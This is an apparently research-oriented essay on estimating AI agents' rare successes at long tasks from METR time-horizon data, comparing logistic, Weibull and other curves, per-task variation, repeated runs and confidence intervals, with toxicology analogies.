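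The curve that best fits the observed data can still give wrong estimates in the tail. *Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment* tested this by giving 2,073 insect larvae various doses of a bacterium, including doses low enough to infect few of them. The researchers set the low-dose results aside, fitted two standard curves to the doses that had infected more than 20% of the larvae, and kept the curve with the lower (better) AIC. In one of the two experiments, the AICs were far apart, at 57 and 112. This standard procedure still led to systematic errors in the estimated risks at low doses.

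### Is an agent's hazard rate constant?

Work on AI agents has gone through a similar series of curves in about a year. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed the exponential curve, reasoning that a long task is a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, so an agent might have a half-life much as a radioactive atom does. Ord plotted exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged by eye that they fitted roughly as well as the logistic curves, better for some agents and worse for others. Since the fit was about equal, Ord preferred the exponential curve because it is simpler.

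If the exponential curve is right, every agent's 80% horizon should be 32% of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, the figure was about 25% (15 minutes against 59), and Ord thought the difference was within the margin of error. But Kwa and colleagues had found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, or 17% to 25% as long, and all of those values are below 32%.

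The paper also contains one of the few published checks on long tasks, although it concerns people. METR's human professionals succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would predict a 6.25% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but theirs was still above 20%. Ord pointed out that the group mixed people of different ability, which could produce this pattern even if each person's hazard rate was constant.

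Hamilton (2026) then fitted the Weibull survival curve to METR's data. The shape parameter k was below 1 for every agent, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and was 0.37 for humans. The human value fits the observation above, since a Weibull curve with k = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours gives a 22% success rate at 12 hours.

This result convinced Ord, who withdraws the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A better fit alone would have been weak evidence, because an extra parameter always improves the fit, but k was also significantly below 1 for every agent. Agents therefore succeed more often on tasks beyond their 50% horizon than the exponential curve implies, and less often on short tasks. The fitted hazard rate can decline even if no agent becomes more dependable as it works, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can have the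 same effect.

Under a Weibull curve with k between 0.6 and 0.9, the 1% horizon is 8 to 23 times the 50% horizon, compared with 6.6 times under the exponential curve. Under logistic curves with the slopes implied by Kwa and colleagues, it is 99 to 380 times. The choice between Weibull and logistic therefore matters far more than the exact value of k.

### Logistic or Weibull?

Hamilton compared the logistic and Weibull curves using a standard measure of fit, and each fit better for seven AIs. A joint analysis of all the results slightly favoured the logistic. Ord still slightly favours the Weibull because he considers it more plausible before seeing any data, but he thinks the bigger lesson may be that nobody knows which curve is right.

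Even k is hard to estimate for a single agent. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an ordinary 80% horizon, so Ord had been quite sure that its k would be closer to the human value. Instead, its k was similar to other agents' values, which Ord found puzzling and thought might be due to noise.

METR (2026) tried a wider range of methods, including:

- a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI
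- logistic curves that never exceed 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks
- the Weibull survival curve
- a curve based on the Cauchy distribution, which has very thick tails
- several methods that smooth the data without assuming a formula

The choice among reasonable methods mattered most for Claude Opus 4.6, changing its estimated 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. These differences are small compared with the statistical uncertainty. The uncertainty range for its 50% horizon was about 5 to 66 hours.

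But the suite had no task longer than 30 hours, only two and a half times this agent's estimated 50% horizon. At that multiple, the matched logistic, probit and Weibull curves from the worked example give success rates of 31%, 32% and 27%. The data therefore end where the curves begin to separate, and METR notes that the data do not meaningfully constrain the curve at long task lengths.

A curve chosen to fix a problem in one tail can also be badly wrong in the other. METR tried the Cauchy curve because agents sometimes fail very easy tasks, and its thick tail allows for that. But the curve is symmetric on the logarithmic scale, so its other tail is just as thick. A Cauchy curve through the worked example's 50% and 80% horizons gives a 10.5% success rate on a 60-hour task, about twice the logistic figure, and a 1% horizon longer than the age of the universe. METR wasn't using the curve to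 estimate rare success and doesn't list it among the curves that predict best.

To compare the curves' predictions, METR removed each family of similar tasks in turn, refitted the curves to the remaining tasks and predicted the results on the removed family. The shared-slope logistic curve did best on both of METR's measures, as it had for Nguyen and Fithian. The Weibull curve and most of the other logistic versions did almost as well.

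This is good evidence that giving each agent its own slope adds more noise than information, but weak evidence about the tail. Suppose the two-hour agent fails a 60-hour task. The logistic prediction of 5.1% adds 0.0026 to the squared error, and the Weibull prediction of 0.05% adds almost nothing. Ordinary misses on medium-length tasks add a hundred times as much as the logistic prediction does here, so a curve could be badly wrong about rare successes and still get a good overall score. Only a success on a very long task would make much difference, and a suite with few such tasks will rarely produce one.

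### Evidence from rare successes

Most of this work was done to find out when agents become dependable. Hamilton wants to know whether a system will fail once in a hundred hours or once in a thousand. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is one twentieth as long under the fitted Weibull curve as under the logistic curve, and calls the difference crucial because much useful work needs that level of reliability.

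The gap between two curves at 99% success is a poor guide to the gap at 1%. In the worked example, where the curves agree at 50% and 80%, the Weibull's 99% horizon is about half the logistic's, but its 1% horizon is 14 times shorter. The Weibull is the more cautious choice for deciding whether to rely on an agent, but the logistic is more cautious for assessing the risk of rare dangerous successes, because it predicts a much higher chance of success on long tasks.

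Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the logistic curve from the Weibull by very rare failures on easy tasks would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Rare successes on long tasks could distinguish them with far fewer. If the two-hour agent tried 60 unrelated 60-hour tasks once each, the logistic would give a 96% chance of at least one success and the Weibull a 97% chance of none. This assumes that shorter tasks have already fixed each curve's parameters accurately. Distinguishing the logistic from the probit would be much harder, because their predicted success rates at 60 hours are 5.1% and 3.8%. A reliable comparison would need about 2,000 tasks.

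Timing one person on each of sixty tasks of that length would still take 3,600 hours of skilled work. Just two or three false passes could also make a Weibull tail look logistic.

How analysts handle zeros also matters. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed MathArena's records of AIs attempting 50 problems from a website that combines mathematics with programming. They sorted the problems into six groups by human solving time and fitted an exponential curve to each AI's average success rates. The fit was often very good, with a median R² of 0.92, where 1 is perfect. But zero has no logarithm, so they dropped every group in which an AI had no successes. Those groups contain most of the information about how quickly success disappears, and leaving them out makes the tail look fatter than it is.

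For GPT-5.4, the strongest AI in their study, Holmes and Schmitt estimate a 50% horizon of 4.1 hours with an exponential curve and 4.3 hours with a logistic one. The curves' 1% horizons are much further apart. Extending the exponential gives 27 hours, while the logistic curve, with an 80% horizon of at most 1.35 hours, gives about 200 hours or more.

Evidence from older agents is easier to get, because METR's suite already includes tasks long enough that these agents rarely succeed. In Hamilton's plot for GPT-4o, the relative difference between the logistic and Weibull curves is extreme at about 1,000 minutes, the long end of the plot. The early versions of GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes, so a 105-minute task is 30 times as long. With the worked example's proportions, the logistic curve would give them a 5% success rate on such a task and the Weibull 0.05%. Analysts could repeat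 the larvae experiment on these agents by fitting each curve only to tasks with success rates above 20% and then checking its predictions on the longer tasks.

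## What a low average success rate is made of

The curves so far describe an *average success rate* over tasks of the same length. One agent with an average of 5% might have a 5% chance of solving each task, while another might always solve one task in twenty and never solve the rest. Their success curves would match at that length, but they would have very different *per-task success rates*, meaning the chance that a new run succeeds at a particular task.

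The difference matters to anyone who wants one particular task done. Given 20 tries at a task picked at random, the first agent has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The second has a 5% chance, because if it fails once it will fail every time. An attacker who tries 20 unrelated targets once each has a 64% chance of at least one success with either agent.

Real agents are somewhere in between. One way to say where is the correlation between two runs of the same task, which is 0 if every task has the same rate and 1 if the agent always or never solves each task. The average in this table is 5% throughout, and the two middle rows assume that per-task rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1:

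| Correlation between runs | Chance that a second run succeeds if the first did | Chance of at least one success in 20 runs at one task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 17% |
| 1 | 100% | 5% |

### Fixed tolerances or chance

Toxicologists can explain the same dose-response curve in two ways. In the first, every animal has a fixed tolerance, and a dose that kills 5% of a group kills the 5% with the lowest tolerances. *Dose-Incidence Relationships Derived from Superposition of Distributions of Individual Susceptibility* (Lutz, Lutz and Andersen, 2006) describes low doses this way, with only the more susceptible individuals responding. In the second, the animals are alike, and each has a 5% chance of dying. For AI, tasks take the place of animals. An agent that always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the others fits the tolerance explanation. An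 agent that has a 5% chance of solving any task fits the chance explanation.

Repeated exposures can show whether deaths are due to chance or to fixed differences in tolerance, which a single exposure cannot. Newman and McCloskey (2000), in *The Individual Tolerance Concept Is Not the Sole Explanation*, imagine a population exposed several times to a dose that kills half of a fresh group, with time to recover between exposures. If deaths are due to chance, 50% of the original animals are left after the first exposure, 25% after the second and 12.5% after the third. If each animal has a fixed tolerance, almost all the deaths occur in the first exposure.

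Their experiments supported both explanations. They put 40 zebrafish into an anaesthetic five times, a week apart, and timed how long each fish took to lose consciousness. Lasting differences between fish accounted for about 72% of the variation left after allowing for body weight, as the tolerance explanation predicts. The mosquitofish results were nearly the opposite. A strong salt solution killed 56% of 360 fish. At least four weeks later, they put the survivors into a similar solution with fish that had previously been exposed only to a harmless dose. If tolerances were fixed, nearly all of the survivors should have lived again, but they died about as fast as the other fish. A second poison, pentachlorophenol, gave the same result.

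The answer can also depend on what has already happened to the population. In *Mortality Pattern of Poecilus cupreus Beetles after Repeated Topical Exposure to Insecticide*, Sowa, Bednarska and Laskowski (2024) gave beetles the same dose of insecticide three times. The three doses killed 53.8%, 18.9% and 6.7% of beetles from unsprayed meadows, which looks as if each beetle had a fixed tolerance. They killed 28.1%, 32.8% and 11.8% of beetles from sprayed fields, which at first looks like chance. Sowa and colleagues think farmers' spraying had already removed the sensitive beetles, and that the remaining ones were so similar that their deaths looked random. The third round had only 15 and 17 beetles, and models based on the two explanations fit about equally well. Ashauer (2024) points out in a published *Correspondence* on the paper that either explanation can fit the same deaths if one assumes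 a different speed of recovery. According to Sowa and colleagues, European and OECD guidance is to use both explanations unless one clearly fails.

Toxicologists can repeat the experiment only on survivors, but an evaluator can rerun every task, including those that the agent solved.

### How often runs of the same task agree

Nguyen and Fithian found that when METR ran an AI on the same task repeatedly, the runs all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent and every task had exactly the success rate that the fitted curve gives for its length, this would happen in about 60% of cases. That figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI. The excess over 60% means that an AI's success rate varies considerably between tasks of the same length.

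Some individual results from METR show the same thing. Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once on only six of METR's public tasks. It never solved three of them, and solved the other three 25%, 25% and 50% of the time. Mixed results are more common near the limit of an agent's ability. Cotra counted 19 tasks longer than eight hours, of which Claude Opus 4.6 solved ten sometimes but not reliably.

The 83% calls for caution for two reasons. First, unanimous failure is weak evidence in the low tail, because six failed runs don't distinguish a task the agent rarely solves from one it can never solve. Second, runs might agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server fault that spoils a whole batch. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, compared runs that METR launched in the same batch with runs it launched separately and found no clear sign of extra agreement within batches.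 But the test was weak, detecting an extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time in simulations.

To allow for differences between tasks, Nguyen and Fithian use *item-response theory*, a set of methods from educational testing. An exam result depends on both the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and the method estimates the two together. Their version has four steps:

1. Each task gets a difficulty. This is the value expected from its human time, plus a random amount shared with similar tasks, plus a random amount of its own.
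2. The logarithm of the odds of success is the AI's ability minus a constant times the task's difficulty. The constant is the same for every AI.
3. The AI's actual rate at the task varies around that prediction, following a beta distribution, because an AI may be unusually good or bad at a task for reasons that a single difficulty score misses.
4. Averaging over all the difficulties that tasks of a given length might have produces the success curve.

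The third step keeps the fit from treating eight identical results as eight independent pieces of evidence. On data not used for fitting, this method beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all twelve measures. But the advantage is clearest at success rates above about 40%, so it is not much evidence about the low tail.

### Typical and average success rates

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "the success rate on eight-hour tasks" can mean the average success rate across those tasks, as it has so far, or the *typical success rate*, which is the rate on a task of average difficulty for its length.

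Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated both quantities from METR's data with another item-response model, and found that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty. For an AI, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23.

In this model, the typical and average 50% horizons are the same, but the 80% horizons differ by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks that are much harder than average lower the average more than easy tasks can raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss put the typical 80% horizon at 21.1 minutes and the average one at 0.8 minutes. METR's figure was about 15 minutes, so Moss concluded that METR was reporting something close to the typical rate and overstating what AIs can do dependably.

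A METR staff member disagreed in the comments. METR fits its curve to all runs at all tasks without calculating an average difficulty, so hard and easy tasks of the same length both affect the curve's shape. Its result should therefore be closer to the average success rate. Moss accepted that "typical" was the wrong description of METR's method, but doubted that the method measured the average either.

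The estimates still differed widely. For an AI that the METR commenter took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's estimate was 110 minutes for the typical 80% horizon and 5 minutes for the average, while METR's was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the average is the right target, but had built a similar model whose 80% horizons for recent AIs were about twice METR's. The statistician suspected the difference came from errors in task lengths. Many of METR's longest tasks have only an estimated human time, and a badly wrong estimate makes a task look unusually easy or hard for its length. Moss's model treats that as a difference in difficulty. Moss thought estimates of 80% horizons currently depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

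This argument was about dependable success. When success is rare, the effect reverses, and the average is higher than the typical rate. Suppose the typical rate at some length is 1%, and task difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 logits. (A *logit* is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a task 2 logits easier has about 7.4 times the odds of success.) The success rate on harder tasks can be at most one percentage point below the typical rate, while the rate on easier tasks can be far above it. The average is therefore about 4.4%, and the easiest sixth of the tasks supply about three quarters of the successes.

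With the same spread, the two rates compare as follows:

| Typical success rate | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 1% | 4.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% |

The spread of 2 logits is illustrative, but any spread shifts the numbers in these directions. If METR's curve is roughly an average, this also applies to the 1% horizons calculated from it earlier. With this spread, at the length where the average success rate is 1%, a task of average difficulty would have a success rate of about 0.17%. Most tasks of that length would have success rates below 1%, and a few would have much higher ones.

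Extra tries help less when tasks vary in difficulty. For the agent with a 4.4% average success rate, 20 runs at one randomly chosen task would produce at least one success about 32% of the time. If all the tasks were equally hard, the figure would be 59%.

### One curve from many mixtures

Differences between tasks could also explain why the tail is long. Hamilton and Ord found that the hazard rate, the chance that an agent fails in the next minute of a task, seems to decline as the task goes on. Zhao proves that a success curve cannot establish this decline, because any logistic curve with a slope β of 1 or less can come entirely from tasks with constant hazard rates, as long as the rates differ from task to task.

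The case β = 1 is easy to work through. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours. Suppose every task has a constant hazard rate λ per hour, so that the agent completes a task of t hours with probability e^(−λt). Let λ vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.5 per hour. Averaging over the tasks gives

p(t) = 1 / (1 + t/2)

which is exactly the logistic curve with h = 2 and β = 1. No task in this mixture gets safer as the agent works. The average hazard rate falls only because the tasks with high rates eliminate the agent early, so the runs that are still going tend to be on easy tasks.

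At 20 hours, this curve gives an average success rate of 9%. If every task had the mean hazard rate of 0.5, the success rate would be e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. Nearly all the successes therefore come from tasks with unusually low hazard rates. Half of the 20-hour tasks have a success rate below 0.1%. About 7% have a success rate above 50%, and these tasks account for more than half of the successes.

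The same curve could also come from tasks whose hazard rates rise or fall along the way. According to Zhao, this ambiguity arises when a logistic curve has β ≤ 1, which is the case whenever its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, so their whole range meets this condition. More tasks or more accurate human times would not resolve the ambiguity as long as the evaluator looks only at the average.

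Repeated runs help show what a low average success rate is made of. If a task has a constant hazard rate, succeeding at it twice is as likely as succeeding once at a task twice as long with the same rate, since e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−2λt). The curve for "two runs both succeed" is then the ordinary success curve read at double the task length. If the agent always or never solves each task, both runs have the same result and the two curves coincide. In Zhao's more general model, the two-run curve is the ordinary curve read at 2^(1/k) times the length, where k is above 1 if hazard rates rise during a task and below 1 if they fall. The model assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length.

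An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, applied the same idea to four runs. The task length at which there is a 50% chance that all four runs succeed was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be 4 times shorter if hazard rates were constant, and the same length if the AI either always succeeded or always failed at each task.

Zhao estimated k for ten leading AIs in METR's newer data. For nine of them, runs agreed significantly more than constant hazard rates would predict, which suggests that hazard rates rise during a task. But this result was no longer significant for any of the ten when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people. In Zhao's simulations, dropping the tasks that all or none of the AIs solved also made runs look less consistent than they were, because it removed some of the differences between tasks.

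The consistency of successes is more useful for estimating rare success. Zhao estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 is about as likely to succeed in both of two runs at a task as in one run at a task 1.45 times longer. Its success curve has a shallow slope of about 0.61, so in the low tail, a task 1.45 times longer has about 80% of the success rate. If Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds once at a very long task, a second run at the same task should therefore succeed about 80% of the time. With an average success rate of 5%, 20 runs at one task would produce a success only about 8% of the time. That figure would be about 11% with constant hazard rates and 64% if all the tasks were equally hard.

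These figures put Claude Opus 4.6 much closer to the agent that solves the same one task in twenty every time. However, they extend a fitted pattern to task lengths for which METR has few or no tasks, and the ten mixed results on Cotra's list suggest that success is less consistent near the model's limit.

### When the first steps get harder

To interpret k as a description of what happens during a task, Zhao must also assume that the first part of a long task is as hard as it would be on its own. Zhao calls this the *prefix assumption*. Evaluators make a similar assumption when they test the stages of a dangerous project separately and multiply the success rates.

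Zhao tested the assumption on chains of simple arithmetic. The AI receives a starting number and two lists, and at each step it multiplies the current number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from the other. Each 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem, with the same numbers and answers. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It did worse on the first 24 steps when the problem continued to step 48, getting them right in 573 of 800 runs, compared with 697 of 800 when the problem ended at step 24.

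The drop was 15.5 percentage points in the pilot and between 9.5 and 14 points in later experiments on new problems. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 points lower on the first 48 steps when the problem had 96 steps.

Much of the effect came from the length of the input. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only the first 24 values, most of the drop remained. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists explained about half of the drop. Zhao could not tell whether the AIs made more mistakes because the right entry was harder to find in a long list or because their reasoning was longer.

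The later steps were harder still. In the pilot, Qwen3-8B's success rate on a 48-step problem would have been about 50 percentage points higher if the second half had been as easy as the first. However, when Zhao posed steps 25 to 48 as a new problem, starting from the correct value, the error rate fell back to about the level of a short problem. Splitting up a task can therefore help a lot, provided somebody can check the intermediate result.

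Arithmetic chains are very different from an agent's work, and both models are small, so the effect may not be the same size for agents. Its direction is still a reason not to multiply success rates from separately tested stages, because the product could be far too high for an agent that has to do everything in one run. The average success curve doesn't have this problem at the task lengths evaluators have measured, because each run covers a whole task. But Zhao also proves that results scored only at the end of a task usually cannot show whether the prefix assumption holds. To test the assumption, an evaluator would have to record whether each run is still on track at a fixed checkpoint, and build longer and shorter versions of the same task.

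### One named hazardous task

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an agent can carry out a specific dangerous task that would take an expert 400 hours, and the success curve gives 1% at that length. If nothing distinguishes this task from others of its length, 1% is the right estimate for a single run, but the agent's success rate over many runs of this task could be zero or close to 100%. At most 2% of tasks of that length can have a success rate of 50% or more, since otherwise the average would exceed 1%.

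The average success rate gives only a range for the chance that repeated runs will produce a success. Over a hundred runs at the task, the chance of at least one success is between 1% and 63%, and METR's data suggest it is nearer the low end.

But a named task is rarely a random draw. METR (2026) warns that a 50% horizon does not mean people can hand all shorter tasks to an AI, and that horizons differ enormously between fields. Horizons on visual computer-use tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks. A hazardous task that depends on laboratory work or on deceiving people may have little in common with the software tasks used to fit the curve.

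A few runs at the task itself can outweigh the curve. With an average success rate of 5% and Zhao's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, one success raises the estimate for the next run to about 80%, and six failures in a row lower it to well below 1%. If all tasks were equally hard, neither result would change the estimate. A single genuine success at a hazardous task is therefore a reason to suspect that the agent can do it regularly. An item-response model can also use other AIs' results at the same task to estimate how hard it is.

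Failures by one version of an agent may be weak evidence of how the next will perform. Claude Opus 4.5 never solved three of the public METR tasks. One of these was a machine-learning research problem, which Claude Opus 4.6 solved in every run.

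## What confidence bounds on a tail estimate cover

A 1% horizon is extrapolated from a fitted curve, so errors in either of the curve's two parameters, the 50% horizon h and the slope β, carry over into it. An evaluator can report the likely size of the resulting error as a confidence interval. But the usual intervals leave out several other sources of error, which in the low tail can be larger than the errors included.

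### How slope error grows in the tail

Taking logarithms of the formula for the p-horizon gives

ln t_p = ln h + L/β, where L = ln((1 − p)/p)

L is zero at 50% success, so the slope has no effect there. L grows as p moves further from 50%, and it multiplies any error in 1/β.

The agent with a two-hour horizon has a slope of 0.86. If the evaluator knows h exactly but the slope has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of 10%, then L/β at the 1% horizon is 5.34, with a standard error of 0.53. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval for ln t_p extends 1.05 either way, which is a factor of about 2.8 in t_p.

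| Success rate | L | 95% factor either way, from slope error alone |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 4.8 |

With errors in h as well, the variance (the square of the standard error) is approximately

Var(ln t_p) ≈ Var(ln h) + (L²/β⁴) × Var(β) − (2L/β²) × Cov(ln h, β)

The last term accounts for correlation between errors in h and β. For the strongest agents, it increases the uncertainty in the tail estimate. Most tasks in the suite are much shorter than these agents' 50% horizons, so the data constrain the curve mainly at short tasks, and a flatter slope moves the 50% crossing to longer tasks. For example, the fitting mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 made every curve slightly too flat, which raised the 50% horizons of strong AIs and lowered those of weak ones. Underestimating a strong agent's slope therefore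 lengthens its estimated 1% horizon through both h and L/β.

METR says its error bars for h have usually been a factor of about two in each direction. That error and a 10% slope error together give an error factor of 3.5 at the 1% horizon if the two are independent, and 4.6 if their correlation is −0.5. The same correlation reduces the factor at the 80% horizon from 2.1 to 1.8. The estimate of an agent's 80% horizon can therefore be fairly precise even when the estimate of its 1% horizon is very imprecise.

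METR also warns that 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% horizon, because a curve with two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately. If an agent does better on tasks near its 20% horizon, its estimated 80% horizon can fall. Results on short tasks affect the estimated 1% horizon in the same way, even though they provide no direct evidence about rare success.

### Why symmetric intervals mislead

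The calculation above uses the *delta method*, which treats the formula as a straight line near the estimate and assumes that errors follow a bell curve. It works well for small errors. But applying it directly to hours gives the two-hour agent a 1% horizon of 415 ± 435 hours, which has an impossible lower bound of −20 hours. Applying it to the logarithm of hours gives a more sensible range of 146 to 1,180 hours.

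Even this range is too symmetric. Because β is in the denominator, underestimating the slope changes the answer more than overestimating it by the same amount. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.69 to 1.03, and the formula gives 1,540 and 174 hours for those values. The upper limit is therefore 3.7 times the estimate, while the lower limit is the estimate divided by 2.4.

*Fieller's interval* allows for this. The evaluator tries every possible task length and asks whether the fitted curve, given its error at that length, is compatible with a 1% success rate there. The interval consists of all the lengths that pass. In this example, where h is known, it is the 174 to 1,540 hours just calculated. With larger slope errors, the two methods give very different answers:

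| Standard error of the slope | Delta method, on logarithms | Fieller's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 146 to 1,180 hours | 174 to 1,540 hours |
| 30% | 18 to 9,600 hours | 58 to 860,000 hours |

If the slope's standard error exceeds about 51% of the slope estimate, Fieller's interval has no upper limit, because the data are compatible with a flat curve that never falls to 1%. The delta method still gives a finite upper limit in this case.

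*Profile likelihood* does a similar job without assuming that errors in h and β follow a bell curve. The evaluator forces the curve to pass through 1% at a chosen length and adjusts everything else to fit as well as possible. A 95% interval includes that length if the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, is at most 1.92 below that of the best fit overall. The method works for any curve family, but the interval will be too narrow if the likelihood doesn't account for the tendency of runs at the same task to agree.

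### METR's bootstrap

A *bootstrap* estimates error by redrawing the data many times and watching how much the answer moves. Kwa and colleagues use a hierarchical version, with 10,000 repetitions of these steps:

1. Draw families of similar tasks at random, with replacement, so that some families appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw runs in the same way.
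4. Refit the logistic curve and record the 50% horizon.

The interval is the middle 95% of the recorded values. METR computes it separately for each AI and gives each task in a large family less weight.

Drawing individual runs without the first two steps would make the interval much too narrow, because runs at the same task tend to have the same result. METR reports that GPT-5 passed every run at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every run at another third. If runs at the same task have a correlation of 0.5, eight runs at one task contain about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

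The intervals in the next table are from METR's January 2026 revision, except the one for Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra gives. They all predate the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November.

| AI | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.8 |
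| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 5.5 |

The lower limits are all roughly half the estimate, but the upper limit gets further from the estimate as an agent's time horizon approaches the length of the suite's longest tasks. Adding long tasks narrows this gap a lot. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit was 4.4 times the estimate before METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Commenting on the older, wider interval, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors admitted having no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

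Comparisons between AIs are more precise than these intervals suggest. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy tasks, every AI's horizon goes up. A developer can therefore be more confident that a new agent outperforms its predecessor than that either agent's horizon estimate is accurate.

The same 10,000 refitted curves would also give an interval for the 1% horizon. For a strong agent, though, that interval would only describe how much the extrapolated curves differ, because resampling old results adds no evidence about tasks that nobody has run.

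### Errors that the interval leaves out

All these calculations assume a logistic success curve. The matching probit and Weibull curves put the two-hour agent's 1% horizon at 171 and 29 hours, both below the 174-hour lower limit of Fieller's interval.

The curve also assumes that difficulty keeps rising with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason why this should hold for tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty levelled off between 100 and 1,000 hours, as it seems to between 2 and 30 minutes, agents would succeed on very long tasks more often than any extrapolation predicts, or less often if it rose more steeply.

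The bootstrap covers some of the uncertainty about tasks by estimating how much the horizon would change if METR built a new suite of the same kind. METR's January revision partly tested this estimate, since it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. Of the seven AIs for which METR lists both an old and a new estimate, six have new estimates within their old intervals. The estimate for the other, a version of GPT-4, fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its old lower limit of 4.0. Seven AIs tested on the same tasks are too few to judge a 95% interval, and the two suites overlap heavily, which should have made agreement more likely.

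A few tasks can still change the estimate a lot. When METR removed its public tasks, about 15% of the suite, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. Most of the drop came from removing five machine-learning research tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

A bootstrap cannot show whether the suite resembles the hazardous tasks a regulator cares about. METR says it mostly builds tasks that AIs cannot do yet but may do within a year or two. If it rarely builds long tasks that look hopeless for AIs, the suite's long tasks will be easier for agents than most tasks of that length, and the fitted tail will be too high. But weak tools or prompts can make an agent look less capable than it is. When METR moved to new testing software, two of the five AIs it compared scored significantly lower on the same tasks.

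### Errors in human times

METR's standard fit also treats every task's length as exactly known, but Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the lengths are experts' guesses, because METR had no valid human timings for those tasks. METR estimated the size of the errors by comparing several people's times on the same task and comparing experts' guesses with later timings. About 80% of single human timings were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of guesses were within a factor of four. Averaging several timings reduces the error, but many of the longest tasks have only a guess.

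These errors in recorded task times flatten the fitted curve. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are shorter than recorded, and easier, so agents pass them more often than they would pass tasks that were truly that long. The opposite happens among the tasks with the shortest recorded times. The fitted success rate therefore falls too slowly with task length, and its low tail is too high. If the two-hour agent's true slope were 10% steeper than the fitted one, its 1% horizon would be about 257 hours instead of 415.

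More data of the same quality would not fix this, because the flattening always goes in the same direction. Widening the interval only partly helps. ErnestScribbler found that including uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals for 50% horizons by just 14%. Moss, who also treated the times as known, warned that the missing uncertainty could matter a lot and could shift the horizons.

METR estimated the bias with SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation). It added extra random errors to the task times, refitted the curve to 200 altered data sets at each noise level, and measured how the horizons changed as the noise increased. It then extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizons without noise.

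For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36% and raised the 80% horizon by 9%. METR did not publish 1% horizons, but for these curves the 50% and 80% horizons determine them:

| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon, before and after correction | Implied 1% horizon, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 and 7.6 hours | 27,000 and 2,900 hours |
| Logistic, slope shared by all AIs | 8.4 and 7.9 hours | 2,000 and 1,900 hours |
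| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 and 6.8 hours | 500 and 120 hours |

The correction changes the first curve's 50% horizon by about a third, but its 1% horizon by a factor of nine. The shared slope hardly changes, so it already avoids most of the distortion for this AI. After correction, the three 50% horizons are within about an hour of each other, but the 1% horizons still range from 120 to 2,900 hours.

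METR puts little weight on the exact size of the correction. When it added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 95% range for the change in the 50% horizon was an increase of 0% to 150%. It could not rule out a true reduction of 0% to 60% for the strongest AIs. A simpler check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered recent AIs' 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%.

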